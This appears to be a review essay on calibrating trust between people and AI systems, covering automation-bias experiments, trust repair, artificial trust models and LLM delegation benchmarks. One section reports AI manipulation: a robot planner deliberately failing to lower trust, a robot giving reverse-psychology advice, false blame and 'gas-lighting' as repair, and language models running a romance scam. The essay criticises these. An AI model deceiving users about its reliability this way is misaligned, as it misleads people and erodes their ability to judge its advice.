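People almost stopped saying "I don't know" when they had access to the AI. It made little difference whether they asked for its advice or saw it automatically, as in the fourth experiment. With no money at stake, they were right on 9.2% of questions with the AI and 27.5% without it, so some must have given up answers they could have got right. In the second experiment, their average confidence was 75.9 out of 100 with the AI and 29.6 without it.

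Financial incentives made people decline to answer somewhat more often, most clearly in the third experiment, but they still declined far less often than without AI. The experiments do not show whether people would respond the same way to an AI that is usually right, in which case answering more questions could be reasonable. They also do not show that trust was the cause, since people may have found it easier to accept an available answer than to leave a question unanswered. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people would have started declining again if they had been told that the AI's answer had a low probability of being correct.

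Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from handing a task to a tool while continuing to think about the problem. In their first experiment, 359 people solved seven problems of a type that tempts people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

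Of these participants, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o as often as they liked. For each problem, hidden instructions made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

| Condition | Correct answers | Followed the AI after consulting it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% | – |
| AI gave right answers | 71.0% | 92.7% |
| AI gave wrong answers | 31.5% | 79.8% |

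Participants consulted the AI on just over half of the problems. Those with access to it were more confident overall than those without (77.0% compared with 65.3%), although about half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as they received more wrong answers. People were more likely to follow the AI's wrong answers if they trusted AI more, and less likely if they scored higher on a test of fluid intelligence. In two further experiments, time pressure and a combination of payment and feedback changed how well people did, but wrong answers from the AI still made them less accurate.

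The term "surrender" goes somewhat beyond this evidence, because people who followed a wrong answer may have read the explanation and found it convincing rather than stopped thinking. Participants rejected wrong answers more often than right ones (20.2% compared with 7.3%), so at least some were judging what they read. But they could have caught many more errors by checking the explanations. In the bat-and-ball problem, for example, it takes a few seconds to work out that a ball at 10 cents means a bat at $1.10 and a total of $1.20.

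An AI that can estimate its own reliability could also decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. When it should decline depends on what the user has at stake. Suppose an engineer uses an AI both for a draft, where any answer with a confidence above 50% is worth using, and for a live system, where she needs 99%. If the AI declines whenever its confidence is below 80%, it will withhold many answers that would have been useful for the draft and still offer answers that are far too risky for the live system. The AI therefore has to set its threshold according to how she will use each answer, or give her a calibrated probability and let her decide.

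## How an AI can detect and correct misplaced trust

An AI can report its reliability accurately and still have no effect on what people do. To correct misplaced trust, it must also estimate how much its partner trusts it, compare that with its own reliability, and act on the difference. Suppose a user expects an AI to be right on 87% of rare cases, but it is right on only 55%. The AI should try to lower her trust on those cases. It cannot observe her trust directly, so it has to ask her or infer her trust from what she does.

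### Inferring trust from choices

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, designed a method for tasks that a person can either do herself or leave to an AI. Let A be the AI's chance of success and T the person's estimate of it, which is her trust. Let M be her own chance of success and C her estimate of that, which is her self-confidence. The method detects overtrust when

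T > C and M > A,

and undertrust when

T < C and M < A.

The system can infer whether T or C is higher from her choices, without measuring either. If she leaves the task to the AI, she presumably expects it to do better than she would, so T > C. The system then only needs to know whether M or A is actually higher. When she keeps choosing the worse option, it sends a "trust calibration cue", a signal meant to make her reconsider.

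This definition can classify an error in self-confidence as misplaced trust. Suppose an engineer is right 80% of the time but thinks she is right 60% of the time, and she correctly judges that the AI is right 70% of the time. She leaves the task to the AI, and the method labels this overtrust even though her trust in the AI is accurate. A cue to reconsider her choice would still help, but a cue that lowered her trust in the AI would make that trust less accurate.

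People also hand over work to save time or effort. To account for this, Okamura and Yamada suggest multiplying M by a factor γ, which is below 1 for someone who would rather be doing something else. With γ at 0.8, the engineer's 80% counts as 64%, so the method no longer flags her use of an AI that is right 70% of the time.

The method was tested in an online simulation in which a drone inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants could accept the drone's automatic inspection or examine the picture themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather. After six checkpoints a storm began, and the drone's reliability fell to 50%, while people who examined the pictures themselves were still right about 86% of the time. An indicator on the screen showed the drone's reliability throughout.

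During the storm, the system sent a cue when a participant chose automatic inspection and had also done so at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. Four groups received different cues and a fifth received none. The table covers the 116 of 194 participants who completed at least 15 checkpoints. The others had steered the drone off its route.

| Cue | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Correct inspections, storm |
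|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon drone with eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| "This choice might not be a good idea" | 17% | 63% | 72% |

Without a cue, people hardly changed their behaviour, despite the thunder, the dark pictures and the reliability indicator. Only the written message made people inspect by hand significantly more than no cue did. It also helped them tell which roads had potholes.

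The differences in the share of correct inspections were not statistically significant, but the 12-point gain with the written message is close to what the increase in inspections by hand should produce. Someone who is right 86% of the time when inspecting by hand should be right 58% of the time overall if they inspect by hand 22% of the time, and 73% if they do so 63% of the time.

Detection was easy in this experiment because the researchers controlled the drone's reliability and knew that people would do better than the drone during the storm. In ordinary use, the AI would have to estimate both its own reliability and the person's. Okamura and Yamada tested only overtrust, so the experiment does not show whether a cue can lead a distrustful person to use an AI that has improved.

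Cues can also become a burden if they come too often. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes a later method, the Predictive Reliance Calibrator, which decides whether to show a cue by estimating how likely a person is to rely on the system with and without one.

### Adapting to reported trust

In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from their symptoms. Participants solved each of 30 problems alone, then again after seeing a simulated AI's advice and its confidence in that advice. After each problem, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

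Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

Srinivasan and Thomason then had the AI give reasons for its recommendation when trust was low, and reasons the recommendation might be wrong when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. Forced pauses also reduced overreliance, but not underreliance. The findings held when a real language model assisted people. The largest effects may be somewhat exaggerated, since each condition had only 20 doctors or 30 laypeople.

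The AI in these experiments responded to how much people trusted it, not to whether their trust matched its reliability. This worked partly because the simulated AIs were right only 71% or 64% of the time, so high trust was usually too high. If an AI is right 98% of the time, a trust rating of nine out of ten may be justified, and arguments against its recommendations would mostly make people doubt correct answers.

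People at work are unlikely to rate their trust after every decision. Srinivasan and Thomason tried several ways of inferring trust from records of the interaction, but none predicted moments of high or low trust accurately enough. Gaze, heart rate and brain activity can provide continuous evidence, but Okamura and Yamada point out that measuring them usually takes special equipment. Choices are easier to observe, but they show which option a person preferred, not how much she trusted the AI.

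### Planning around trust

A system can also consider a person's trust before it acts. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) presents a robot planner that predicts how each action will change a person's trust, and how that change will affect what the person does next. The planner uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method for choosing a series of actions when an important fact is hidden. Here the hidden fact is the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7.

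The planner needs four inputs: the state of the task, a model of how trust changes after a success or failure, a model of how trust affects the person's choices, and the reward for each outcome. It assigns a probability to every level of trust and updates these probabilities as the person acts. It then chooses the robot's next action to maximise the team's expected reward over the whole task.

In the experiments, a person and a robot arm cleared three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or take the object herself. The last column of the table applies the earlier rule for when relying on the robot is worthwhile.

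| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in | Robot's chance of success needed to rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 | Any |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 0 | More than 67% |
| Glass | 3 | −9 | 0 | More than 75% |

Chen and colleagues tested a planner that accounted for a person's trust in a robot. Someone who barely trusts the robot can safely let it move a bottle but should stop it from taking the glass. The planner used models fitted to data from 222 people, and it had the robot start with the bottles and leave the glass until last. They compared it with a planner that ignored trust and started with the glass because that earned the most points, and the robot succeeded every time.

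In an online experiment with 201 participants, people stepped in less often with the trust-aware planner, by 54% for the can and 31% for the glass. In an experiment with a real robot and 20 participants, the reductions were 100% for the can and 71% for the glass. The team earned significantly more with the planner in both experiments.

These results show that the order of actions matters, but they are weaker evidence that a robot needs to estimate trust. The comparison did not include a robot that always moved the safest objects first, which might have done as well. Chen and colleagues also found that including trust in a model of people's choices only slightly improved its fit to the data.

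### When the team gains from less trust

Suppose the robot drops the glass 90% of the time. The team loses an average of 7.8 points (0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 3) when the robot tries, so the person should step in, and she is more likely to do so if she trusts the robot less. Chen and colleagues simulated this case, but also let the robot fail on purpose and cut the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3 points.

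The planner first had the robot reach for the can to find out how much the person trusted it. If she let it continue, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles so she would be more likely to stop it when it reached for the glass.

Failing with all three bottles loses 0.9 points, which is worthwhile if it raises the chance that she saves the glass by more than 12 percentage points (0.9 / 7.8). If each bottle were still worth one point, that chance would have to rise by more than 38 percentage points.

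A planner that maximised trust rather than team reward had the robot reach for the glass first. Trust was lowest at the start, so the person would probably step in and never see the robot fail. If she did see it fail, she would have less trust to lose. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the team averaged −1.65 points with this planner, compared with −1.36 with the one that maximised team reward. The difference is modest and comes from simulated people, but it shows why high trust is a poor goal for a system that sometimes fails.

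The deliberate failures would give the person a more accurate view of the robot's chances with the glass, but by misleading her about how well it handles bottles. The robot arm could not speak, but an AI that can use language could instead warn her that it usually drops glasses, and then move the bottles properly.

### Repairing and dampening trust

Trust repair means trying to raise trust that is too low, usually after a failure, and trust dampening means trying to lower trust that is too high, ideally before one. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) gives examples of what a robot might say after delivering an item to the wrong room.

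| Repair | Example | What the person learns about the next delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Apology and promise | "I'm sorry for the mistake. I'll make sure it doesn't happen again" | The robot promises to do better, but gives no reason to expect it |
| Short explanation | "I mixed up the room numbers" | What went wrong, but not whether it will happen again |
| Long explanation | Dirt on the camera caused the error, and someone has cleaned the lens | What went wrong, and that someone has fixed it |
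| Denial | "I didn't make a mistake" | The robot blames the room information it received |

According to a research overview in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), combining an explanation with an apology is one of the most effective ways to repair trust. Detailed explanations work better than general acknowledgements. In one study, robots that corrected their own mistakes without asking restored trust better than those that waited for approval or did nothing.

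Promises and denials are riskier ways to repair trust. In another study in that overview, a promise to improve raised trust more than a simple explanation did. But *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites research in which trust fell more sharply after a broken promise than after simpler repairs, and says that denial can work less well than no repair.

Attempts to repair trust also lose their effect when failures continue. The World Economic Forum (2023) describes an experiment in which 240 people worked with a robot that made mistakes and then apologised, denied the mistake, explained it or promised to do better. After three mistakes, none of these strategies fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness. This is reasonable, because a third apology is little evidence that the robot won't make a fourth mistake. In an experiment with 100 people, Esterwood and Robert found that the effect of a repair,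 especially a promise, depended on the person's attitude towards robots.

An explanation can prevent trust from falling when a partner does something unexpected but not necessarily wrong. *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 82 people took part in a virtual military mission with a robot that left the planned route. Trust fell if the robot gave no reason and stayed stable if it explained itself. The effect on trust of the new route turning out better or worse than the plan was the same whether or not the robot had explained itself.

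Results with language models are mixed. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab and Buccella, 2025) compared chatbots' apologies for three kinds of error. People generally preferred apologies that explained the error, but after a biased answer they preferred an apology that acknowledged the answer's emotional effect, and after an invented fact they had no clear preference. Preferences about wording may not predict whether people rely on the chatbot's next answer. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), trust depended on whether a model's plans were correct, and adding explanations made no significant difference.

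To dampen trust, an AI can warn that it may do badly in the current conditions, state its limits or ask for help. The clearest measured effects come from the written cue in the drone experiment and from the arguments Srinivasan and Thomason's AI gave against its own advice. Both came after people had begun to rely on the system, so they are only indirect evidence about lowering expectations before the first failure.

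### Relationship equity

People who work together for months may judge a partner's apology by their whole history with that partner. *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2019) calls this history relationship equity, a store of goodwill that grows with each helpful or friendly act and shrinks with each harmful or hostile one. The idea draws on John Gottman's research on couples, which tracked the running total of partners' positive acts minus their negative ones.

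In the theory, a large store of goodwill, or equity, lets a partnership absorb an occasional failure, while even a small failure can shake a partnership that has little. Partners with little equity agree on explicit rules, such as when one must check the other's work, and work more informally as their equity grows.

De Visser and colleagues propose that a robot protect trust by predicting when its behaviour will disappoint its human partner. It can lower the partner's expectations before a failure it expects, and it should repair trust after one it did not expect. Warnings about failures that never happen also do harm, because they make the robot seem worse than it is.

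The 2019 paper does not test the theory's ten propositions. De Visser and colleagues write that the model is not ready to be implemented in software, and they deliberately leave open how to measure trust. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) still describes validation as future work. The evidence behind the idea comes largely from couples and human teams, so it remains uncertain whether a robot can build up goodwill that protects it when it later fails.

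*Making an agent's trust stable in a series of success and failure* (Tsumura and Yamada, 2023) reports a related experiment. In each of five rounds, an animated agent tried to identify animals in three pictures. It got all three right in the first round, for example, and all three wrong in the second. Among the 198 people in the analysis, trust was more stable when the agent showed empathy through gestures and comments on its own performance.

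Tsumura and Yamada think this stability helps people build appropriate trust. That is true if trust settles near the agent's average success rate and the swings around that average are unpredictable. But if the agent has really become worse, stable trust means people have failed to notice. Goodwill carries the same risk in a team. Partners may stop checking a robot because it is pleasant to work with, although its manner is little evidence of how often it is right.

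### Calibration or manipulation

An AI that can estimate and change a person's trust can also exploit that trust. De Visser and colleagues assume that team members are sincere and benevolent, but their list of possible trust repairs includes "gas-lighting", which they define as stating that no error occurred. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a study in which blaming outside causes was the most effective explanation. A system rewarded for restoring trust could learn to give this honest-sounding explanation whether or not it was true.

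A robot can manipulate a person even when its only goal is the team's goal. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a robot that advises a person whether to wear protective gear before searching a building. The simulation assumes that a distrustful person tends to do the opposite of what the robot recommends. If her trust is 0.2, she follows its advice 20% of the time and does the opposite 80% of the time. To get her to wear the gear, the robot then does best by advising against it.

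When Guo and colleagues programmed a robot to maximise only the mission reward, it learned to manipulate a distrustful teammate by recommending the opposite of the best action. It learned this because they assumed that a distrustful person does the opposite of what the robot recommends. They did not test this assumption on people, and if distrustful people instead ignore the robot and use their own judgment, the manipulation gains nothing.

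Language models can win trust for harmful purposes. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), people chatted for seven days with human and language-model partners that followed the same script for a romance scam. They trusted the language models more than the human partners and complied with the models significantly more often. When a model risked exposure, people readily accepted excuses such as "Sorry, I am so forgetful today", which repaired their misplaced trust.

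Even a sincere apology can do harm if it restores trust in an AI that is still unreliable. Suppose an AI's reliability has fallen from 95% to 85%. After several errors, the engineer's trust in it drops to 80%, below the 90% she needs for a client report, so she rightly stops using it. An apology raises her trust to 95%, and she starts using it again, losing an average of 0.5 hours per question. If the developer had first fixed the fault and restored reliability to 95%, the same apology would have saved her an average of 0.5 hours per question.

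The AI should therefore aim to make trust accurate rather than high. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) moves in this direction by proposing "trust satisficing", or trust that is good enough, in place of trust repair. Guo and colleagues instead corrected their manipulative robot by rewarding it for gaining trust, mostly early in the mission. This removes its incentive to keep trust low, but the same reward could also lead a robot to encourage overtrust.

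An AI that tries to correct a user's trust should disclose what it is doing and why. Making trust more accurate is not enough, because the robot that failed on purpose with the bottles also did that. In the drone experiment, the written cue was open, since participants could see that the system was questioning their choice. An AI that argues against its own advice could tell the user that it does so because she has been accepting nearly all of its advice.

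Disclosure can reduce the influence of manipulative advice. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposed a language model's manipulative tactics. The 238 people who used it rated their intention to rely on the advice at 3.23 on average, compared with 4.24 for 250 people without it. A debriefing afterwards lowered the second group's rating only to 3.63, so exposing the tactics during the conversation seems to have worked better than revealing them later. The ratings measure only intentions, and the interface might also put people off honest advice.

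To find out whether an intervention has improved calibration, researchers need to measure separately how people respond to right advice and to wrong advice. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 questions, and the AI is right on 70 of them and the person on the other 30. The table compares two warnings.

| Condition | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Correct decisions out of 100 |
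|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 80% | 50% | 71 |
| Warning that makes her doubt everything | 60% | 30% | 63 |
| Warning that makes her doubt the right cases | 80% | 30% | 77 |

A study that reported only overreliance would show the same improvement from both warnings, even though one of them makes the user's decisions worse. Because Srinivasan and Thomason measured both overreliance and underreliance, they could see that pauses helped with only one of them.

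This test also guards against an AI that misjudges its own accuracy. If an AI is right 60% of the time but estimates 90%, it will mistake a user's accurate 60% trust for undertrust and try to persuade her to rely on it more. If it succeeds, she will follow more of its wrong advice, and the test will show the harm even though the AI was sincere.

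## How an AI can judge how far to rely on its partners

An AI in a team may also have to decide who gets a task, whether to check a partner's work, or when to step in. These decisions require artificial trust, the AI's estimate of how far it can rely on a partner for a given task. Hebert Azevedo-Sa and colleagues introduced the term in 2021 to distinguish an artificial agent's trust from a person's. Artificial trust, like a person's, can be too high or too low. For example, a car with too much trust in a drowsy driver leaves her at the wheel too long, while one with too little trust in an alert driver takes over when she would have driven more safely.

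### Hidden traits and visible cues

Centeio Jorge (2026), in *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, defines trust as a belief about someone's trustworthiness. If x is the agent that trusts and y is its partner, then

T(x, y, τ, ε) = Bₓ(trustworthiness of y towards x, for task τ in situation ε).

T is trust and Bₓ is x's belief. For an AI, a belief is a stored number it can revise. The formula includes x on both sides because the same driver may follow one system's instructions and ignore another's.

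An AI has to judge a partner's trustworthiness by inferring hidden traits, which Centeio Jorge calls krypta, from visible cues, or manifesta. Which traits matter depends on the task. If a task only requires someone to be in a certain place on time, punctuality may be the only one that matters.

Centeio Jorge uses two main beliefs from earlier work by Rino Falcone and Cristiano Castelfranchi. The belief about competence is whether the partner can do the task, and the belief about willingness is whether the partner will do it. External factors, such as a locked door or a missing permission, can still prevent a competent and willing partner from succeeding. The AI decides based on these beliefs and the risks, then observes the outcome and updates its beliefs.

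Her example is a car that either a person or an AI can drive. Normally the person drives and the AI gives instructions, but the AI takes over if it detects danger. Suppose the AI tells the driver not to change lanes because another vehicle is approaching in the fog. If the AI took over, it would avoid a collision 90% of the time. The driver will avoid one only if she is both able and willing to follow the instruction. If ability and willingness are independent, the AI can multiply their probabilities.

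| Driver | Able to follow | Willing to follow | Avoids a collision | Best action for the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert and cooperative | 98% | 98% | 96% | Leave her in control |
| Drowsy | 80% | 98% | 78% | Take over |
| Doubts the car's warnings | 98% | 80% | 78% | Explain the warning, or take over if there is no time |

The drowsy driver and the doubtful one are equally likely to avoid a collision, but they need different responses. An explanation will not wake the drowsy driver, but if it raises the doubtful driver's willingness to 95%, her chance of avoiding a collision rises to 93%, and she should keep control. To estimate her willingness, the car therefore also has to estimate how much she trusts it.

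The car can raise its estimate of the driver's willingness if she stays in her lane, but if it takes over, it cannot observe what she would have done. Centeio Jorge describes this belief update but does not formalise or test a method for it.

### What explains people's behaviour

Centeio Jorge first tried to build artificial trust from ability, benevolence and integrity, the traits in Mayer and colleagues' model. Fifty-four participants spent ten minutes collecting products in a simulated supermarket, shown as a two-dimensional grid. Two simple artificial agents, X and Z, repeatedly asked for products, and each participant chose which agent to help. The participant could then bring the product, give up, or lie by pressing "Collected" without having found it.

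To make the traits vary, Centeio Jorge divided participants into four groups. One group could see every product from anywhere in the shop, another imagined that agent X was a friend, and a third imagined earning money in proportion to their personal score. The fourth played without these changes. Afterwards, everyone rated their own ability, benevolence and integrity. The table shows how closely these ratings matched some of the cues an AI could observe.

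| Trait | Visible cue | Correlation with self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Time taken per product | −0.2 |
| Benevolence towards X | Share of successful tasks done for X | 0.3 |
| Integrity | Honesty about collecting products | 0.1 |

These correlations are weak, although participants' overall self-ratings correlated at 0.5 with the share of X's requests they completed. Centeio Jorge also asked 50 of the participants about their goals. Thirty-nine said they tried to collect as many products as possible, and 34 said they tried to collect them as fast as possible. About half chose products that looked easy to find, and a similar number chose products that were close. Only two set out to help X in particular. She concludes that people mainly weighed effort against reward, and that this explained their choices better than the three traits did.

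The conclusion is plausible, but the only evidence for it is one question about goals and her own reading of how people played. She did not measure the effort and reward of each choice and test whether they predicted choices better than the three traits did. Something besides effort and reward also seems to have mattered. A lie earned ten personal points, the same as a real success, and required no searching, though the team lost five points. Someone who cared only about effort and personal points would have lied every time, but hardly anyone lied. Participants may have been honest, or they may have behaved well because they were on a call with the researcher. Either way, a trait that barely varies between people cannot explain why they act differently, even if it affects what they all do.

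Centeio Jorge next studied willingness in an experiment where 72 people rescued victims in a simulated disaster area, working with two virtual robots in turn. Some victims were in water, where the participant's character moved slowly and a sensor beeped. Centeio Jorge asked participants to imagine disliking the water and to spend as little time there as possible. On average, they rated their willingness to work in water at 3.75 out of 6, compared with 5.78 for dry ground.

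One robot assigned each person the areas they were most willing to work in. The other gave everyone the same plan, which split the effort equally. Half the participants could change the plan before the mission began.

| Result | Plan based on willingness | Same plan for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of changes people made to the plan | 0.37 | 1.20 |
| Would rather work with this robot again | 56% | 25% |
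| Trust in the robot, when people could change the plan (out of 7) | 5.04 | 4.82 |
| Trust in the robot, when they could not (out of 7) | 5.03 | 5.06 |

People preferred the robot that considered their willingness, but they did not trust it significantly more. When they ranked what a robot should consider in assigning tasks, most put achieving all the goals first, speed second and their own willingness third. Twenty-one wrote that willingness should count for less when a task is more important. They also thought willingness would matter more over a year of missions than in a single mission.

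This experiment tested whether people like plans that respect their preferences. It did not test whether willingness predicts what people will do. Every team rescued all the victims within the time limit, so an AI that ignored willingness would have predicted success just as well. Willingness would matter more in work that people can put off, do badly or refuse.

The robots learned participants' willingness by asking them, which is simpler than inferring it from behaviour but takes participants effort to answer. Centeio Jorge talked to experts, including firefighters, about a planning table based on competence and willingness. Their comments suggested that users might not have the time or interest to supply all the information the table requires.

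### Matching a partner's capabilities to a task

An AI also needs a way to learn from outcomes and apply the lesson to tasks its partner has never tried. Ali, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2021) describe a model that does this in *Using Trust for Heterogeneous Human-Robot Team Task Allocation*. The model represents a task by the level of each capability it requires, from 0 to 1, and a partner by the levels they have demonstrated. It starts by treating every level of a partner's capability as equally likely, then narrows the range as the partner succeeds or fails at tasks. Trust is the probability that the partner will succeed at a task, which is higher when their capability exceeds what the task requires.

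To see how an update works, suppose a robot is learning how well a person can lift and place heavy parts. She succeeds 90% of the time if her capability is at least what the task requires and 20% of the time if it is not. For a task that requires 0.6, the chance that she is capable enough starts at 40%, so the robot's trust in her is

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48.

She then succeeds. The chance that she is capable enough rises to 0.36/0.48, or 75%, and trust for the same task rises to

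0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.725.

The same success also changes the robot's trust in her for easier and harder tasks she has not tried. The last column shows what would have happened if she had failed.

| Capability the task requires | Trust at first | After success at the 0.6 task | After failure at the 0.6 task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.23 |

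The robot then assigns the next task by expected reward. If a failure earns nothing, Ali and colleagues calculate this for each team member as

trust × reward for success − cost of using that member.

Suppose success at the 0.6 task earns 10 points, using the person subtracts 3 and using the robot subtracts 1. If the robot would succeed 40% of the time, its expected reward is 3. The person's expected reward is 1.8 at first, so the robot does the task itself. After her success, her expected reward rises to about 4.3, and the robot should give her the next task.

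Ali and colleagues illustrate the model with a partner who has two capabilities. The estimates of both converged on the true values after 800 observed tasks. In practice, a robot will have to rely on a new colleague before it has observed them do 800 tasks, and the paper leaves open how long learning would take outside the illustration.

The model also doesn't account for willingness. If the doubtful driver ignores a warning, the AI records a failure and lowers its estimate of her driving. It may then take over on roads where she would have driven well, when it should have explained its warnings.

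### How well language models decide when to rely

An AI can estimate its partner's reliability correctly and still make the wrong decision, for example by spending resources on a check that cannot change what it does next. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested seven language models on such decisions. They designed their scenarios so that they could calculate the best decision exactly. In Chen's escape game, described earlier, agents checked each other more or less often, but the results did not establish how much checking would have been best.

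There are 324 scenarios, covering work such as resolving conflicting advice, delegating tasks and teaching a partner. In each, a model makes three decisions in a row about simulated partners. The prompt states how likely the partners are to succeed, how their reliability may change, and the cost of every action and failure. Depending on the scenario, the model can delegate, check, help or take over. The best action has the lowest value of

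expected cost now + expected cost of the best later decisions, given what the action reveals.

In one scenario, a partner can do three jobs, of types X, Y and X. For each type, there is a 70% chance that the partner is good at it. The partner succeeds at 90% of jobs of a type it is good at and 30% of other jobs. The model can delegate a job for free and see the result, or pay for a backup that guarantees the job succeeds but reveals nothing about the partner.

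| Job | Loss if the partner fails | Price of the backup |
|---|---|---|
| First (X) | 4 | 1.8 |
| Second (Y) | 8 | 2.6 |
| Third (X) | 12 | 3.5 |

After the first job, a software change has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's ability at X, which is then equally likely to be good or poor.

Suppose the model delegates the first job and the partner succeeds. The chance that the partner is good at X rises from 70% to 87.5%, but the software change lowers it to 72.5%. The partner then has a 73.5% chance of completing the third job. Delegating that job has an expected loss of 3.18 (12 × 0.265), so the model should not pay 3.5 for the backup. If the partner fails the first job, its chance of completing the third falls to 51%. The expected loss from delegating is then 5.88, so the model should pay for the backup.

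The result of the second job should not affect this decision, because ability at Y is not evidence of ability at X. To decide well, the model needs both kinds of specificity that Lee and See describe. It has to judge its trust in the partner separately for each type of job, and give less weight to evidence from before the software change.

Over all three jobs, the expected loss is 6.63 if the model delegates the first job and 7.54 if it pays for the backup. Of the 0.91 difference, 0.68 comes from the first job, where delegating has an expected loss of 1.12. The other 0.23 comes from what the model learns about the partner in time for the third job.

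The table shows the results for all seven models. The last three columns cover scenarios in which Chu and Huang looked for particular mistakes.

| Model | Best decisions | All three decisions best | Unneeded tests bought (of 32) | Useful tests skipped (of 42) | Paid more at first to learn (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% | 26 | 0 | 12 |
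| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% | 13 | 4 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% | 29 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% | 21 | 8 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol made the best decision at all three stages in 314 of the 324 scenarios. The scores for DeepSeek and Qwen understate how well they judged their partners, because some of their answers were unreadable, which ended the scenario and counted as an error. DeepSeek's mistakes also led to small losses, and only Sol lost less per decision relative to what was at stake.

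In the scenarios that offered a test before the work began, the models' most common fault was buying tests they didn't need. In one scenario, testing a junior researcher's contribution cost 0.30 and would have reduced later losses by only 0.046, yet every model except Sol bought the test. Across the seven models, 61 of the 108 unneeded tests would have been useless even if free, because no result could have led to a better decision.

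Some models that bought too many tests also missed chances to learn from ordinary work. In a route-planning scenario, a model could reserve the routes suggested by two advisers or rely on one adviser. Reserving both routes had a slightly lower initial cost (1.837 compared with 1.860), but the model would learn only whether at least one route had worked. Relying on one adviser let the model learn whether that adviser was any good, and lowered the total cost from 9.28 to 8.68. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 reserved both routes.

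Sonnet was willing to buy information when it was offered as a separate audit. Seven of the 15 scenarios of this kind had a matching version with such an audit, and Sonnet bought it in all seven, but it never chose the more informative division of work in the originals. Counting how often an AI checks its partners would therefore be a misleading measure of how well it learns about them.

Chu and Huang also gave the models 36 pairs of histories that differed in the evidence about a partner. Sonnet correctly changed or kept its decision in every pair, but both of its decisions were the best available in only 31. In one pair, the best response was to keep the ordinary contract after a partner's success and choose a more expensive contract that rewarded performance after a failure. Sonnet and Gemini chose the performance contract after success and an even more expensive guaranteed one after failure,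 so they reacted in the right direction but paid for too much protection both times.

Models also helped the wrong partner. In an assembly task, Sonnet helped the partner whose chance of success would rise by 22.5 percentage points instead of the one whose chance would rise by about 16. But the second partner's contribution mattered more to the later work, so helping that partner would have led to a lower total cost (12.4 compared with 14.3).

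Better estimates of reliability did not remove these problems. In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities that their partners were good or poor. GPT-6 Luna corrected four decisions but got three wrong that it had previously got right. For Haiku, the figures were six and five. At least for these models, much of the difficulty was in turning calibrated trust into a decision.

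Sol's result shows that a language model can make this kind of decision almost perfectly when it knows the rules. But the prompts stated how the partners behaved, and an AI working with real colleagues would not be given such a description. Each model also ran each scenario only once, so small differences between models may not be repeatable.

### When the person knows something the AI does not

In practice, an AI has to estimate from past cases when a person will do better than it will. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, study systems that send each case to either a person or an AI. If all errors are equally bad, the system should choose the person when

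chance that the person is right on this case > chance that the AI's best answer is right.

The average accuracy of an AI and its human partner is not enough to decide which of them should handle a given case. Suppose a hospital's AI is right on 90% of a large group of scans that the system can't tell apart. A doctor is right on 87% of them, so the system sends every scan to the AI. But half the scans belong to patients she has treated for years, and she is right on 99% of those and 75% of the others. If the AI is equally accurate on both halves, a system that could distinguish them would be right on 94.5% of the scans by sending her long-term patients' scans to her and the rest to the AI.

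If something in the scans distinguishes the two halves, the system can learn it from more data. It then needs calibrated estimates for smaller groups of cases. Nalisnick and colleagues show that this need grows with the person's expertise. An expert may be better than the AI only on cases that differ slightly from the rest, and the system has to find them.

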